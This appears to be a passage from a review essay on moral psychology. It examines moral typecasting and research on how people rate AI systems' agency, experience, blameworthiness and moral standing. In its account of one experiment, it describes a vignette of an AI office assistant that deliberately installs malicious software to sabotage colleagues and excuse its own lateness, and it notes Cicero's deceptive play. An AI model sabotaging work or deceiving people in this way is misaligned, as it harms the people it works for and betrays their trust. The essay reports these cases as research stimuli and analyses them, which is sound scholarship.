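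The most direct evidence against typecasting comes from how people judge someone who has suffered and then does good. Typecasting predicts that a victim will get less praise for a kind act, as well as less blame for a cruel one, because being a patient makes someone look less like a moral agent. Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021) tested this in three experiments in *Good deeds and hard knocks*. In the first, 348 people read about Jane, who regularly did something helpful, such as giving up her seat on the subway. On a scale from 0 to 6, her praise rating was 3.96 if her parents had abused and neglected her and 3.36 if they had been loving. In the second, 400 people rated a similarly helpful man 6.60 out of 9 for praise and admiration after a miserable life and 5.90 after a happy one.

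Neither experiment found a reliable difference between the character who had suffered and one whose past went unmentioned, so a happy childhood may have reduced praise as much as a bad one increased it. In the third experiment, however, 226 participants read about John, who volunteers at a homeless shelter, and gave him more credit if he had been an abused orphan (5.91 out of 7) than if they knew nothing about his childhood (5.29).

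Robbins and colleagues suggest that people treat past suffering as a handicap and are more impressed by goodness that overcomes it. Their own data don't support this mechanism, since participants thought volunteering took John about as much effort whatever his childhood had been like. Before participants learned about the volunteering, they rated the abused John lower on agency than the John with no history (4.68 against 5.24), as typecasting predicts, but they later gave the abused John more moral credit.

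Participants also judged how much blame and punishment John would deserve if he harmed someone. The abused John scored 5.94 and the John with no history scored 6.21. Typecasting predicts a lower score for the abused John, but the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

*Virtuous victims* (2021), a set of 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, found that people often credit victims of wrongdoing with better moral character than non-victims. They don't do the same for victims of accidents, and they don't expect the victims of wrongdoing to behave any better. A defender of moral typecasting could reply that good character is different from the capacity to act rightly or wrongly, but the original theory covered heroes as well as villains, so it should have applied to praise too. Present evidence better supports the claim that suffering reduces blame than the claim that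 it reduces every kind of moral agency.

### Typecasting as an equation

A recent attempt to put the theory into mathematical form shows where it needs limits. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the wrongness of an act as

*W* = *k* (*A* × *P* × *H*)^*α*

where *A* now stands for how intentional the agent seems, *P* for how vulnerable the patient seems and *H* for how far the act seems to cause the harm. The numbers *k* and *α* allow for the type of act and for how easily a culture is outraged. Typecasting comes in as a separate rule about how people see any one party, *A* ∝ 1/*P*, so that the more vulnerable someone seems, the less intentional he seems. Varshney concludes that AI systems, which people see as having high agency and almost no capacity to suffer, are "the ultimate villain". Because people can't morally punish or forgive a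 machine, he expects them to look for a human being to hold accountable as well. He offers the model as a translation of the existing theory, without new evidence.

The typecasting rule works only for things that people already believe have a mind, and only for changes in how people see them. Taken literally, it would make a rock seem boundlessly intentional, because a rock has no vulnerability. It would also prevent healthy adults from scoring high on both qualities, but adults did score high on both in 2007. Varshney's choice of intentionality is also hard to reconcile with Study 4a, in which Jeffrey seemed equally intentional in both versions but less sensitive to pain in the one where he had done something wrong. Since people rate machines only low to moderate in agency, an AI system could seem to have almost no vulnerability and still be far from the ultimate villain.

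### Four predictions

Together, the 2007 mapping and typecasting give four predictions about machines:

1. Machines draw blame when they do harm, but little sympathy when others harm them.
2. How much people blame a machine depends more on the agency they see in it than on the experience.
3. Doing wrong makes a machine look less able to be wronged.
4. Looking able to suffer, or having been harmed, lowers the blame a machine gets.

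The mapping gives the first two, and typecasting the last two.

The first prediction can come true even if the third and fourth are false. Suppose people rate how much a delivery robot can be wronged, and give it 2 out of 7 where they would give a person 6. The robot then runs over a child's foot, and people blame it but still rate it 2. The first prediction has held and the third has failed, because the low rating came from the belief that the robot can't feel, not from what it did. Similarly, in Varshney's formula for wrongness, zero vulnerability makes the product zero, so harming the robot isn't wrong at all, even before the typecasting rule is applied. The fourth prediction could also fail while the first holds, if people blamed a robot that seems to feel pain as much as one that doesn't, but still blamed ordinary robots and felt no sympathy for them.

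To test the third prediction, a researcher therefore has to show people the same machine with and without a misdeed. The machine should also seem somewhat sentient to begin with, so that its rating for experience has room to fall. The robot Kaspar, seen from the back, already scored so near the bottom of that scale that even the worst crime could hardly have lowered its rating.

The wording of the question used to measure moral patiency also matters. Most of the 2009 studies asked how much something hurts. But Robbins and colleagues, in their experiment on John, found almost no relation between how much feeling people initially attributed to him and how wrong they thought it would be to harm him. People might lose sympathy for a machine because they think it deserves whatever it gets, even though they see it as no less able to feel. That would be a moral judgement about the machine, not evidence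 of typecasting. The rival dehumanisation account holds that wrongdoers seem to have less mind of every kind. If it is right, people should see a guilty machine as having less agency as well as less experience.

The fourth prediction is riskier than the third, because there are good reasons to expect the opposite. If a machine seems able to suffer, people may think it has more of a mind in general, and so see it as more of an agent. On Strawson's account it would also become a better target for resentment, since something that can suffer might also be able to feel remorse. Even if blame fell, that wouldn't prove typecasting was the cause. If people learn that users abused a chatbot for months before it turned nasty, they may excuse it because they think the abuse corrupted its behaviour, as they might excuse a dog that someone had trained to bite.

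## How 14 real AI systems were rated in 2025

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 adults in the United States how much mind they saw in actual AI products and whether they would hold those products responsible for anything. The answers help test these predictions on machines. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

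Each participant rated 13 entities drawn at random from a list of 26, of which 14 were AIs. Three of the AIs were chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, which offers mental health support), and two were voice assistants (Alexa and Siri). DALL-E generates images, and AgentGPT carries out tasks on its own. AlphaZero plays chess and Go, and Cicero plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate and betray each other. The other five AIs had bodies: a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, a four-legged industrial robot called Spot, a humanoid called Sophia and a robot puppy called Jennie. For comparison, the list also included a plate, a rock, a hard drive, a river, a corporation, five animals from an ant to a chimpanzee, a toddler and an adult.

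Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, then answered eight questions about it on scales from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Two measured experience by asking about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. The agency questions don't mention morality, so a link between agency and moral agency in this survey isn't true by definition.

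| Scale | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.01 (rock) | 21.85 (Jennie) | 39.42 (Cicero) | 93.72 |
| Experience | 3.64 (plate) | 4.86 (Roomba) | 16.87 (Jennie) | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | 9.33 (plate) | 23.20 (Roomba) | 54.58 (Tesla) | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | 11.74 (rock) | 18.41 (Roomba) | 35.92 (Jennie) | 95.39 |

### Less agency than an ant

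Every AI scored higher on agency than the hard drive but lower than the ant, the chimpanzee, the corporation and the adult. By contrast, Kismet scored higher than the chimpanzee in 2007. Even AgentGPT, which was described as able to achieve complex goals, scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT.

The scale does not simply rank intelligence, though. Participants seem to have rated the ant above the toddler, since the ant's score was clearly higher than Cicero's, while the toddler's was too close to Cicero's to count as different. This may be because the ant's description mentioned building nests and defending the colony, and because two-year-olds have little self-control.

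The descriptions probably affected the AIs' ratings too, because participants were unfamiliar with several of the systems. They read that Cicero could negotiate, cooperate and deceive well enough to compete with the best human players, while ChatGPT's description mentioned conversation and answering questions but nothing like planning. Cicero's lead may therefore reflect the wording of its two-sentence description as much as any settled opinion of Cicero.

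Participants rated most of the AIs near the bottom of the scale for experience. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. The robot puppy scored highest among the AIs, but still far below an ant and slightly below a corporation. So people do see more agency than experience in AIs, mainly because they see so little feeling in them.

### More moral agency than mind

The AIs scored higher on the moral scales. Raw scores may not be comparable across scales, since 40 for planning and 40 for responsibility needn't mean the same thing, but the AIs also ranked higher relative to the animals. The Tesla was rated as having less agency than an ant, but its moral agency rating was statistically indistinguishable from a chimpanzee's. ChatGPT's moral agency rating was level with a cat's, and the Roomba's with a crab's. The AIs rose relative to the animals partly because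 people credit an animal such as a cat with a fair amount of agency but don't think it can do much wrong. All the AIs still scored far below the corporation and the adult.

All 14 AIs scored lower on moral patiency than the ant, the river and the corporation. Participants rated the river as having almost no mind but gave it a high score for moral patiency, so they can think it wrong to harm something without believing that it suffers. The four highest-scoring AIs (Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla) all have bodies that someone could damage. Participants may have been thinking partly of the owner's loss, although Ladak and colleagues ran an extra analysis that they think makes this explanation unlikely.

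Overall, the AIs scored higher for moral agency than for moral patiency, consistent with the first prediction. But the corporation fits that prediction better than any machine does. It scored high for agency, low for experience, very high for moral agency and only moderately for moral patiency. The AIs show the same pattern much more weakly, and the Roomba barely shows it, since its two moral scores are less than five points apart.

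Cicero, the AI with the most agency, was among the least blameable. It scored above only the Roomba and AlphaZero on moral agency, even though participants had read that it uses deceptive strategies. The Tesla scored highest, even though its description said that it drives under human supervision. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about the harm each system could do. A car can kill someone, and a bad mental health chatbot can damage its users, but Cicero only plays a board game. This explains the high scores of the Tesla, Wysa and Replika, but not why Sophia, a robot that gives speeches, scored about as high as the two chatbots. Cicero's low score also fits the suggestion from the 2009 experiments that competence alone doesn't make people think of someone in moral terms.

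### Does the moral agency scale measure fault?

If participants were thinking about harm, their answers may be weak evidence of whether they saw the machine as a wrongdoer. One of the two moral agency questions was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person. Someone could answer "a great deal" about the Tesla because running over a pedestrian is terrible, without thinking the car would be guilty of anything. The Tesla's score of 54.58 could be the average of about 80 for the wrongness of the harm and 29 for the car's responsibility, or of two answers near 55.

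The severity of the harm can't fully explain the ratings, because a falling plate can also injure someone and the plate scored only 9.33. Participants apparently called a harm wrong only if the thing that caused it had acted in some way. The two answers also tended to rise and fall together, since the scale's published reliability implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. But if that figure covers all 26 entities, much of the correlation could come from the contrast between plates and people, and the correlation among the AIs could be weaker.

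Other surveys have asked about responsibility on its own. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults in October 2025 about generative AI, which produces text and images. About 65% agreed that these systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, and 11% disagreed. Only 20% agreed that the systems can tell right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample denied that AI can tell right from wrong but still wanted it held responsible.

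Many of these people probably took "held responsible" to mean that somebody should answer for what AI does, and they had no way to name the company in their answers. A literal reading seems less likely, because it would mean they wanted to punish something they think can't know better, which they would hardly do to a child.

Most people don't blame an AI when they can blame someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the legal fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI itself. Only 36% gave the AI any fault in either case. The jurors had just learned some legal tests for fault, such as whether a party had taken reasonable care, so they may have been stricter than people are in everyday life.

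How often jurors blamed the AI depended heavily on what it had done. They gave it some fault in nearly 40% of verdicts when it leaked an author's manuscript or deleted a shop's data. They did so in 16% when a scammer used a fake voice recording that might or might not have come from the AI, and in 10% when its diet plan was harmless and a friend's advice to fast caused the damage. All four cases involved a fictional system with the same name, so this variation supports the idea that ratings of a machine's moral agency depend heavily on the harm people connect with it.

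### Agency, experience and blame

The second prediction was that blame depends more on the agency people see in a machine than on the experience. Ladak and colleagues could test this better than the 2007 survey could, because the same person rated an entity's mind and its moral agency. For the 14 AIs, they estimated that

moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

after allowing for the fact that some participants give higher ratings in general and some AIs get higher ratings from everyone. If one participant gives ChatGPT 10 points more for agency than another does, the equation predicts 2.8 more points for moral agency. Ten more points for experience predict 2.6, which is practically the same. On this evidence, the second prediction fails.

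A different calculation in the same article is kinder to it. When Ladak and colleagues analysed all 26 entities together and let the effects differ between AIs and everything else, the figures were:

| | Effect of agency on moral agency | Effect of experience on moral agency |
|---|---|---|
| AIs | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0.42 | −0.01 |

Once agency is known, experience adds nothing for people, animals and objects, as the theory holds. It does add something for AIs, though here agency matters more than three times as much. Both calculations suggest that experience counts for more when people judge AIs than when they judge people, animals or objects, but they give different estimates of how much more. Participants' agency ratings also varied more between AIs than their experience ratings did, so agency would explain more of the differences between AIs even if one point of each had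 the same effect.

Experience might matter because, as Strawson's account suggests, people resent only those they think capable of remorse. Alternatively, participants who are willing to attribute any feelings to a chatbot may give it higher ratings on every question. Ratings that people give one after another can't separate these explanations, so experiments that vary how much mind a machine appears to have are better suited to testing them.

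Agency and experience together account for only about 11% of the variation in the AIs' moral agency scores. The equation predicts a score of 31.54 for an AI with no agency and no experience, and 42 for a typical AI, with 30 for agency and 8 for experience. Three quarters of the typical AI's predicted moral agency therefore does not depend on how much mind people see in it.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even weaker connection. They asked their jurors the same agency and experience questions about the AI systems they use in daily life. The share of fault a juror gave the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and both correlations could be due to chance. But the jurors were rating their own chatbots, not the system on trial. Their answers to the two agency questions also agreed only loosely, which would make any real link with agency look weaker than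 it is.

Some research doesn't apply here because it measures a different kind of moral agency. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people about taking moral advice from chatbots. Those who saw more agency in a chatbot also thought it more capable of moral judgement. But being capable of moral judgement is different from deserving blame, and the survey's model left out experience.

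### Has the gap between agency and experience narrowed?

Chatbots have become far more capable since Ladak and colleagues chose their 14 systems, and many more people talk to them. One might expect people to see more mind in them as a result. The best evidence on this comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, who asked about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in November 2024 and again in August 2025. Ten questions appeared both times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

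| | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.58 | 5.22 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| Gap | 3.44 | 3.03 |

The gap narrowed a little, but only because people rated the models' intellect lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity may be the cause. The two samples also differed slightly, because the researchers excluded people who knew a lot about AI from the first study and people who used it a lot from the second.

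These categories only roughly match agency and experience. The cognitive questions covered reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering and intelligence, some of which people would attribute even to ordinary software such as a spreadsheet. The "emotional" questions covered free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. The low scores therefore show that people doubt whether language models intend anything, which is at least as relevant to blame as whether they feel. In Chen and colleagues' longer list of 40 capacities from 2024, bodily capacities such as feeling tired averaged 1.12, barely above the minimum.

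One would most expect people to see experience in companion chatbots, and Replika did score slightly higher for experience than ChatGPT in the 2025 ratings. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum and had them chat with a Replika character for 15 minutes. Before the chat, participants rated AI in general 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Afterwards, they rated the character 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. The average experience rating didn't rise even though half the participants had read that the character had a "deep mind and emotion". The study was small and included only one short conversation, so it can't show how months with a companion might affect these ratings. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, several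 days of friendly chat made a chatbot seem slightly more alive, but not reliably more like a human.

The newest figures also show little sign of change. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, 66% of participants gave the AI they use every day a zero for both pain and pleasure. Unlike adults, children in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* gave a chatbot called SmartBot about as much agency as a woman called Ms. Shelby, but they gave it significantly less experience. The adults' low agency ratings may therefore be learned.

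### How many people think AI can already feel?

Averages near zero can hide a minority who believe that AI has feelings. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences, and 20% believed this of at least some existing AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the survey's next wave, in late 2024, 17% said that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% said that they don't and 38% weren't sure. The fall from 20% to 17% is small, but one would expect a rise if better chatbots were steadily persuading people.

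People may also have been thinking of different machines when they answered. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of respondents said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and 8% said robots or science fiction.

*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 67% of US residents attributing some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the research to Colombatto and Fleming, adds that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. The higher figure can be reconciled with the lower one, because someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT is slightly conscious has attributed "some" consciousness to it, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" if asked whether it is sentient. That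 person may not feel much sympathy for it either.

The US public as a whole may see a little more mind in the 14 AIs, and have a little more sympathy for them, than the 2025 ratings suggest. Ladak and colleagues recruited their participants on the site Prolific. In the late 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific and to 1,099 people in a more carefully representative sample. Only 11% of the Prolific participants believed that sentient AIs exist. They scored about five points lower on an index of mind perception (40.62 against 45.61), and differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't explain that gap. They also expressed less moral concern for AIs, even though 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample.

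## Machines that do harm: do they look less like possible victims?

The people who rated those 14 AI systems read descriptions of what each one does, which didn't mention harm to anyone. To test the third prediction, that doing wrong makes a machine look less able to be wronged, researchers need a machine that does something wrong. Two teams have run such experiments, one with a care robot that attacks an old man and the other with an office assistant that sabotages its colleagues' work.

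### Rival forecasts about a wrongdoer's mind

If moral typecasting is right, people should see both heroes and villains as having the same agency as before or more, but less experience. Dehumanising people means seeing them as less than fully human, for example as lacking reason and self-restraint like an animal, or warmth like a machine. If this is how people respond to wrongdoing, they should see wrongdoers as having less agency as well as less experience, and people who do good as having no less of either.

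Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, tested the two predictions against each other in six studies. In the first, 60 people read about a young man named John. Some read that he mugs people at night and cheats on his girlfriend, others that he gives people food and shelter, and the rest only that he works in retail. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mugger's agency 3.35, the shop worker's 5.06 and the charitable John's 5.95. A man who tortured stray cats and dogs also scored lower than a harmless one, as did a white-collar criminal and a man who tried to hijack a bus. Even a tobacco company seemed to have less agency when its cigarettes were unusually dangerous than when they were unusually safe.

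The mugger also lost moral standing, scoring 4.02 against the shop worker's 5.89. In these studies, moral standing meant how much compassion and protection he deserved, which is close to moral patiency. Both theories predict this drop, but for opposite reasons. According to typecasting, a wrongdoer gets less concern because he seems more of an agent, whereas Khamitov and colleagues argue that he gets less because he seems less of one. In their data, people who saw little agency in John tended to grant him little moral standing. But participants gave both ratings within a few minutes, and anyone disgusted by John could have marked him down on everything.

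The choice of agency questions also tilts the results towards the dehumanisation account. Three of the seven asked whether John could tell right from wrong, understand how others feel and restrain his impulses. Mugging people is evidence about all three abilities, but little evidence about his memory. Gray and Wegner had measured moral agency mostly by blame and intention, and a mugger can deserve a lot of blame but score low on self-restraint. So the results refute the claim that wrongdoers seem to have more of the capacities from the 2007 survey, but they don't settle whether blaming someone makes them look less able to suffer.

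The last of the six studies suggests why people see less agency in wrongdoers. Its 114 participants rated John's agency at 3.79 on average if he mugged someone because he needed money for food, and 3.26 if he did it for fun. Apparently they took senseless harm as a sign of poor reasoning. Participants who saw more agency in John also tended to see more experience, or capacity to feel, in him (a correlation of 0.62). A trade-off between the two would have produced a negative correlation, though people who give high ratings to everything would push the correlation up.

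### A care robot attacks an old man

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) ran three experiments in which a robot was the wrongdoer. Each experiment had different participants, who rated the robot's agency, experience and consciousness from 1 to 7.

In the first study, 125 people read about robots that might one day work as carers, then about an old man who trips and a care robot that either attacks him or fails to support him. In the second, 112 people saw a picture of a human-like robot beside an old man about to fall. The robot was swinging a club at him, reaching out to catch him or showing no reaction. In the third, 129 people watched a short animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the old man in the back or ran over and knelt beside him as he fell.

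| How people saw the attacking robot | Agency | Experience | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, compared with a robot that failed to help | lower | no clear difference | lower |
| Picture, compared with a robot that helped | no clear difference | lower | no clear difference |
| Picture, compared with a robot that did not react | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
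| Animation, compared with helping (robots and humans together) | lower | lower | lower |

Swiderska and Küster conclude that the results consistently favour dehumanisation over typecasting, but only the animation gives the full pattern. The text version hardly tests either theory, because its readers barely saw the attack as intentional. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), they rated it 2.86, not reliably higher than the 2.40 they gave the failure to help. Yet they thought the attack was clearly wrong. Many of them presumably imagined a malfunction. A carer that malfunctions seems less capable of planning and self-control than one that reacts too slowly, and this difference can be explained without dehumanisation.

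The pictures solved this problem, since people rated the attack with the club 5.89 for intention. They also included the only robot that neither attacked nor helped, which makes them the best test of the third prediction. The attacker scored 2.67 for experience, the helper 3.39 and the unresponsive robot 2.42. The attacker therefore scored no lower than the unresponsive robot, but 2.42 is already close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a lower score. The helper may have scored higher because its face looked frightened for the old man, a possibility Swiderska and Küster raise themselves. The evidence from the pictures is weak in any case, as the overall test across the three capacities fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

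The effects were larger in the animation. The published test statistics imply that the attacker scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the helper for agency and about 0.5 lower for experience. These differences were similar for the robot and the human, so people don't seem to have a special way of judging violent machines. But the animation had no neutral version, so we can't tell whether the kick lowered the ratings or the rescue raised them.

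The result still counts against typecasting, which expects villains and helpers to look alike. Instead, the helper scored higher on both agency and experience.

People rated this robot's agency at 4.35, close to the human's 4.50, which sets it apart from the AIs in the surveys. But they rated its experience at only 2.91, against 5.32 for the human. They judged the kick about equally wrong and equally intentional whether the robot or the human delivered it. Seeing a robot run across a room and kneel, or take aim at someone's back, seems to give people a stronger sense of its agency than reading a two-sentence product description. If typecasting applies to any machine, it should apply to this one, because people clearly saw it as a wrongdoer.

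### The man beside the robot

Participants who watched the same animation rated the old man's likely suffering at 5.68 when he was with the robot and 6.09 when he was with the human. Swiderska and Küster take this to mean that the same injury seems less serious when a robot inflicts it, perhaps because harm from a lesser mind carries less moral weight.

The figures don't quite show that, because the lower average rating of the man's suffering includes ratings from people who saw the robot come to his aid. Swiderska and Küster don't report whether the difference was larger after the kick. They found no reliable difference in how much empathy people felt for him, and they describe the analysis as exploratory, meaning they hadn't set out to test this.

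If the finding holds up, typecasting will have trouble explaining it. In the 2009 study of a hijacked train, people saw a bystander as the opposite type to whoever was next to him. By that logic, the old man should have looked especially sensitive beside a robot that can barely feel, but he looked less sensitive. The dehumanisation account also has trouble explaining a result from the same laboratory. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) varied good and bad intentions in scenes that included robots as victims, and found that the intentions had no direct effect on mind perception.

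### An assistant sabotages the office

A second set of experiments used much larger samples and measured moral concern instead of perceived feeling. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an assistant that does calculations, finds information and writes summaries in an office with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone else's work, and many colleagues are told off for performing badly. In the neutral version, it downloads specialised software through the normal procedure and the day passes without incident.

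In Study 1, 720 Americans read about either "an AI-based chatbot assistant" or a human personal assistant. In Study 2, 684 others read about an assistant called Ezal, described as a human in half the stories and as "a smart artificial assistant" in the other half. Earlier participants had found the name neither very human nor very machine-like.

Participants answered three sets of questions on scales from 1 to 7. For negative moral agency, they rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority had forbidden it. For positive moral agency, they rated how likely it was to do good things, such as saving someone at its own risk. For moral patiency, they said how far they agreed with statements such as that it deserves respect. These were the averages for Ezal:

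| | Neutral | Immoral | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, negative moral agency | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| Human, negative moral agency | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| AI, positive moral agency | 4.71 | 3.16 | −1.55 |
| Human, positive moral agency | 4.97 | 2.70 | −2.27 |
| AI, moral patiency | 4.89 | 3.64 | −1.25 |
| Human, moral patiency | 6.45 | 4.76 | −1.69 |

This is the clearest support for the third prediction so far, because the comparison is with a neutral machine and the machine's moral patiency rating had plenty of room to fall. It fell by more than a point. The human's rating fell even more, but measured from the bottom of the scale, both fell by a little under a third. Misconduct seems to reduce people's concern for a machine by about the same proportion as their concern for a person. The machine ends up lower because it started lower, with even the blameless AI getting only about as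 much concern as the human saboteur.

Study 1 points the same way, but its published figures contain mistakes. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot lost some moral patiency by misbehaving, but the printed averages show a gain, from 3.23 to 3.45. Three of the four averages are identical to those for assistants in general, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place. They also write that negative moral agency rose more for the chatbot than for the human, but their averages show a rise of 1.90 for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human.

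The story itself may also have influenced the answers. The researchers gave the chatbot a very human motive, wanting an excuse for being behind with work, and so described it as having some of the mental capacities they were asking about. Participants also sometimes lost track of what they were reading about. Manoli and colleagues excluded 139 people from Study 1 and 182 from Study 2, many because they couldn't correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a human.

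### More of a wrongdoer, less of a mind

The two sets of experiments measured agency differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Swiderska and Küster asked what the robot was capable of, including whether it understood right and wrong, and the violent robot seemed to have less agency than a helpful one. Manoli and colleagues asked what Ezal was likely to do, and its ratings for negative moral agency more than doubled. A machine that has just wrecked a network can seem both more likely to break the law and less able to understand why it shouldn't.

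Neither scale quite measures moral agency in the sense of being able to deserve blame. People expect a dog that has bitten a child to bite again, so they might give it a high score for bad behaviour without thinking it guilty of anything. The rise in negative moral agency therefore shows that people changed their minds about the AI's character, or at least its reliability, but not that they came to see it as more responsible.

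The two studies agree more on whether harmful machines look like possible victims. People granted the harmful machine less feeling than a helpful one and less concern than a neutral one. But in the study with pictures, they didn't grant the harmful robot less feeling than a neutral one. This contrast between feeling and concern is only suggestive, because the studies used different machines and different crimes. It fits the possibility that people think a guilty machine deserves less concern without thinking it feels less.

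### From one AI to all of them

Manoli and colleagues also tested whether people hold one assistant's misconduct against other assistants. In Study 1, participants did so about equally for chatbots and humans. After reading about the saboteur, they expected worse behaviour from chatbot assistants (3.93 versus 2.74) and human assistants (3.49 versus 2.67) in general. Moral patiency ratings fell by just under 0.4 points for both groups.

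In Study 2, the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the AIs suffered more for what one of them had done:

- **Negative moral agency** rose from 2.51 to 3.61 for AIs, but only from 4.05 to 4.15 for humans.
- **Moral patiency** fell from 4.28 to 3.65 for AIs and from 6.59 to 6.34 for humans.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much alike, as they tend to see members of any group they don't belong to. That seems plausible, because after the sabotage participants showed about as much concern for AIs in general (3.65) as for the AI that had committed it (3.64), but still showed far more concern for humans in general than for the human culprit.

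"Double standard" is a strong term for this. People have met thousands of humans and know that some are dishonest, so they learn little about humans from one more dishonest assistant. Most people know much less about AIs, so it's reasonable for them to learn more from a single case. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than other participants expected from humans when nothing bad had happened (4.05). The human assistant's behavior may also have affected how participants saw humans in general. Manoli and colleagues treat the 0.25-point fall in humans' moral patiency as no change, but their reported standard errors suggest that it was larger than chance would usually produce.

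Similar spillovers occur when an AI merely performs badly. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people generalised more from an algorithm's mistakes in handling government welfare than from a human official's. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had used several algorithms became less willing to use unrelated ones after one performed poorly. Since these failures needn't involve wrongdoing, a general loss of confidence in AI may explain part of what happened to Ezal's innocent relatives, though it's less clear why it would make them seem less deserving of respect.

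### Typecasting or plain dislike?

People may care less about a machine that has done harm because they have typecast it as a moral agent, or simply because they dislike it. Dislike explains rather well why the effect spreads to other AIs, because people easily extend dislike to a whole group. Typecasting would explain the spread only if people also regarded all AIs as having taken part in the harm.

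Researchers have used statistics to try to rule out dislike as the explanation. Manoli and colleagues asked participants how much they liked the assistant, and report that the results held when they controlled for liking and several other traits. When Khamitov and colleagues controlled for how much participants liked the man who tortured animals, the difference in moral standing disappeared. Both analyses are weak evidence about the role of dislike. Ratings of the man's harmfulness and likeability correlated at −0.90, so holding one constant leaves little variation in the other. Also, if people dislike someone because of what he did, controlling for dislike removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

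In another study, Khamitov and colleagues varied likeability directly. In one version, a vegetarian called David is witty and good company but slips extra-hot sauce into people's hamburgers because he enjoys seeing meat-eaters suffer. In another, he helps at an animal shelter and annoys his friends by nagging them about their diet. In a third, he is good company and sells perfume. The plan partly failed, because the prankster was meant to be likeable and people liked him least. But they liked the nag much less than the perfume seller (3.76 against 5.32) and still gave the two almost identical moral standing (6.06 and 6.03), while they gave the prankster 4.46. So being tiresome doesn't reduce people's concern for a man, at least if he is kind to animals, but hurting others does.

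Anger is a more plausible explanation than dislike. In the study about John's motives, participants who imagined that he had mugged their mother rated his moral standing at 3.57, while those who imagined that he had mugged a gang member rated it at 4.79. Both groups saw about the same agency in him. Gray and Wegner could answer that John gets more blame for mugging somebody's mother, which makes him more of a moral agent by their measure. As long as the wrongdoer is a villain, typecasting and anger predict much the same thing.

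Typecasting predicts that machines that do good, like those that do harm, will look less like possible victims, but the evidence suggests the opposite. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices between beings whose descriptions varied at random. Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to pick a being if it acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than if it didn't at all. None of the 11 features had a stronger effect. The figure for cooperating with humans was 17.6 points. Greater autonomy and intelligence also made a being seem more wrong to harm, but their effects were smaller.

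A being that acts on its own judgement of right and wrong is about as clear a moral agent as a machine could be, yet people wanted to protect it more. Ladak and his co-authors suggest that people find AIs threatening and so care about them only if they mean well. If so, the AI called Ezal lost people's concern because it did not mean well. The experiment is an imperfect test of typecasting, because participants read about the beings' dispositions rather than their deeds and were never asked how much the beings could feel. People may think it worse to harm a good machine only because it has done nothing to deserve harm.

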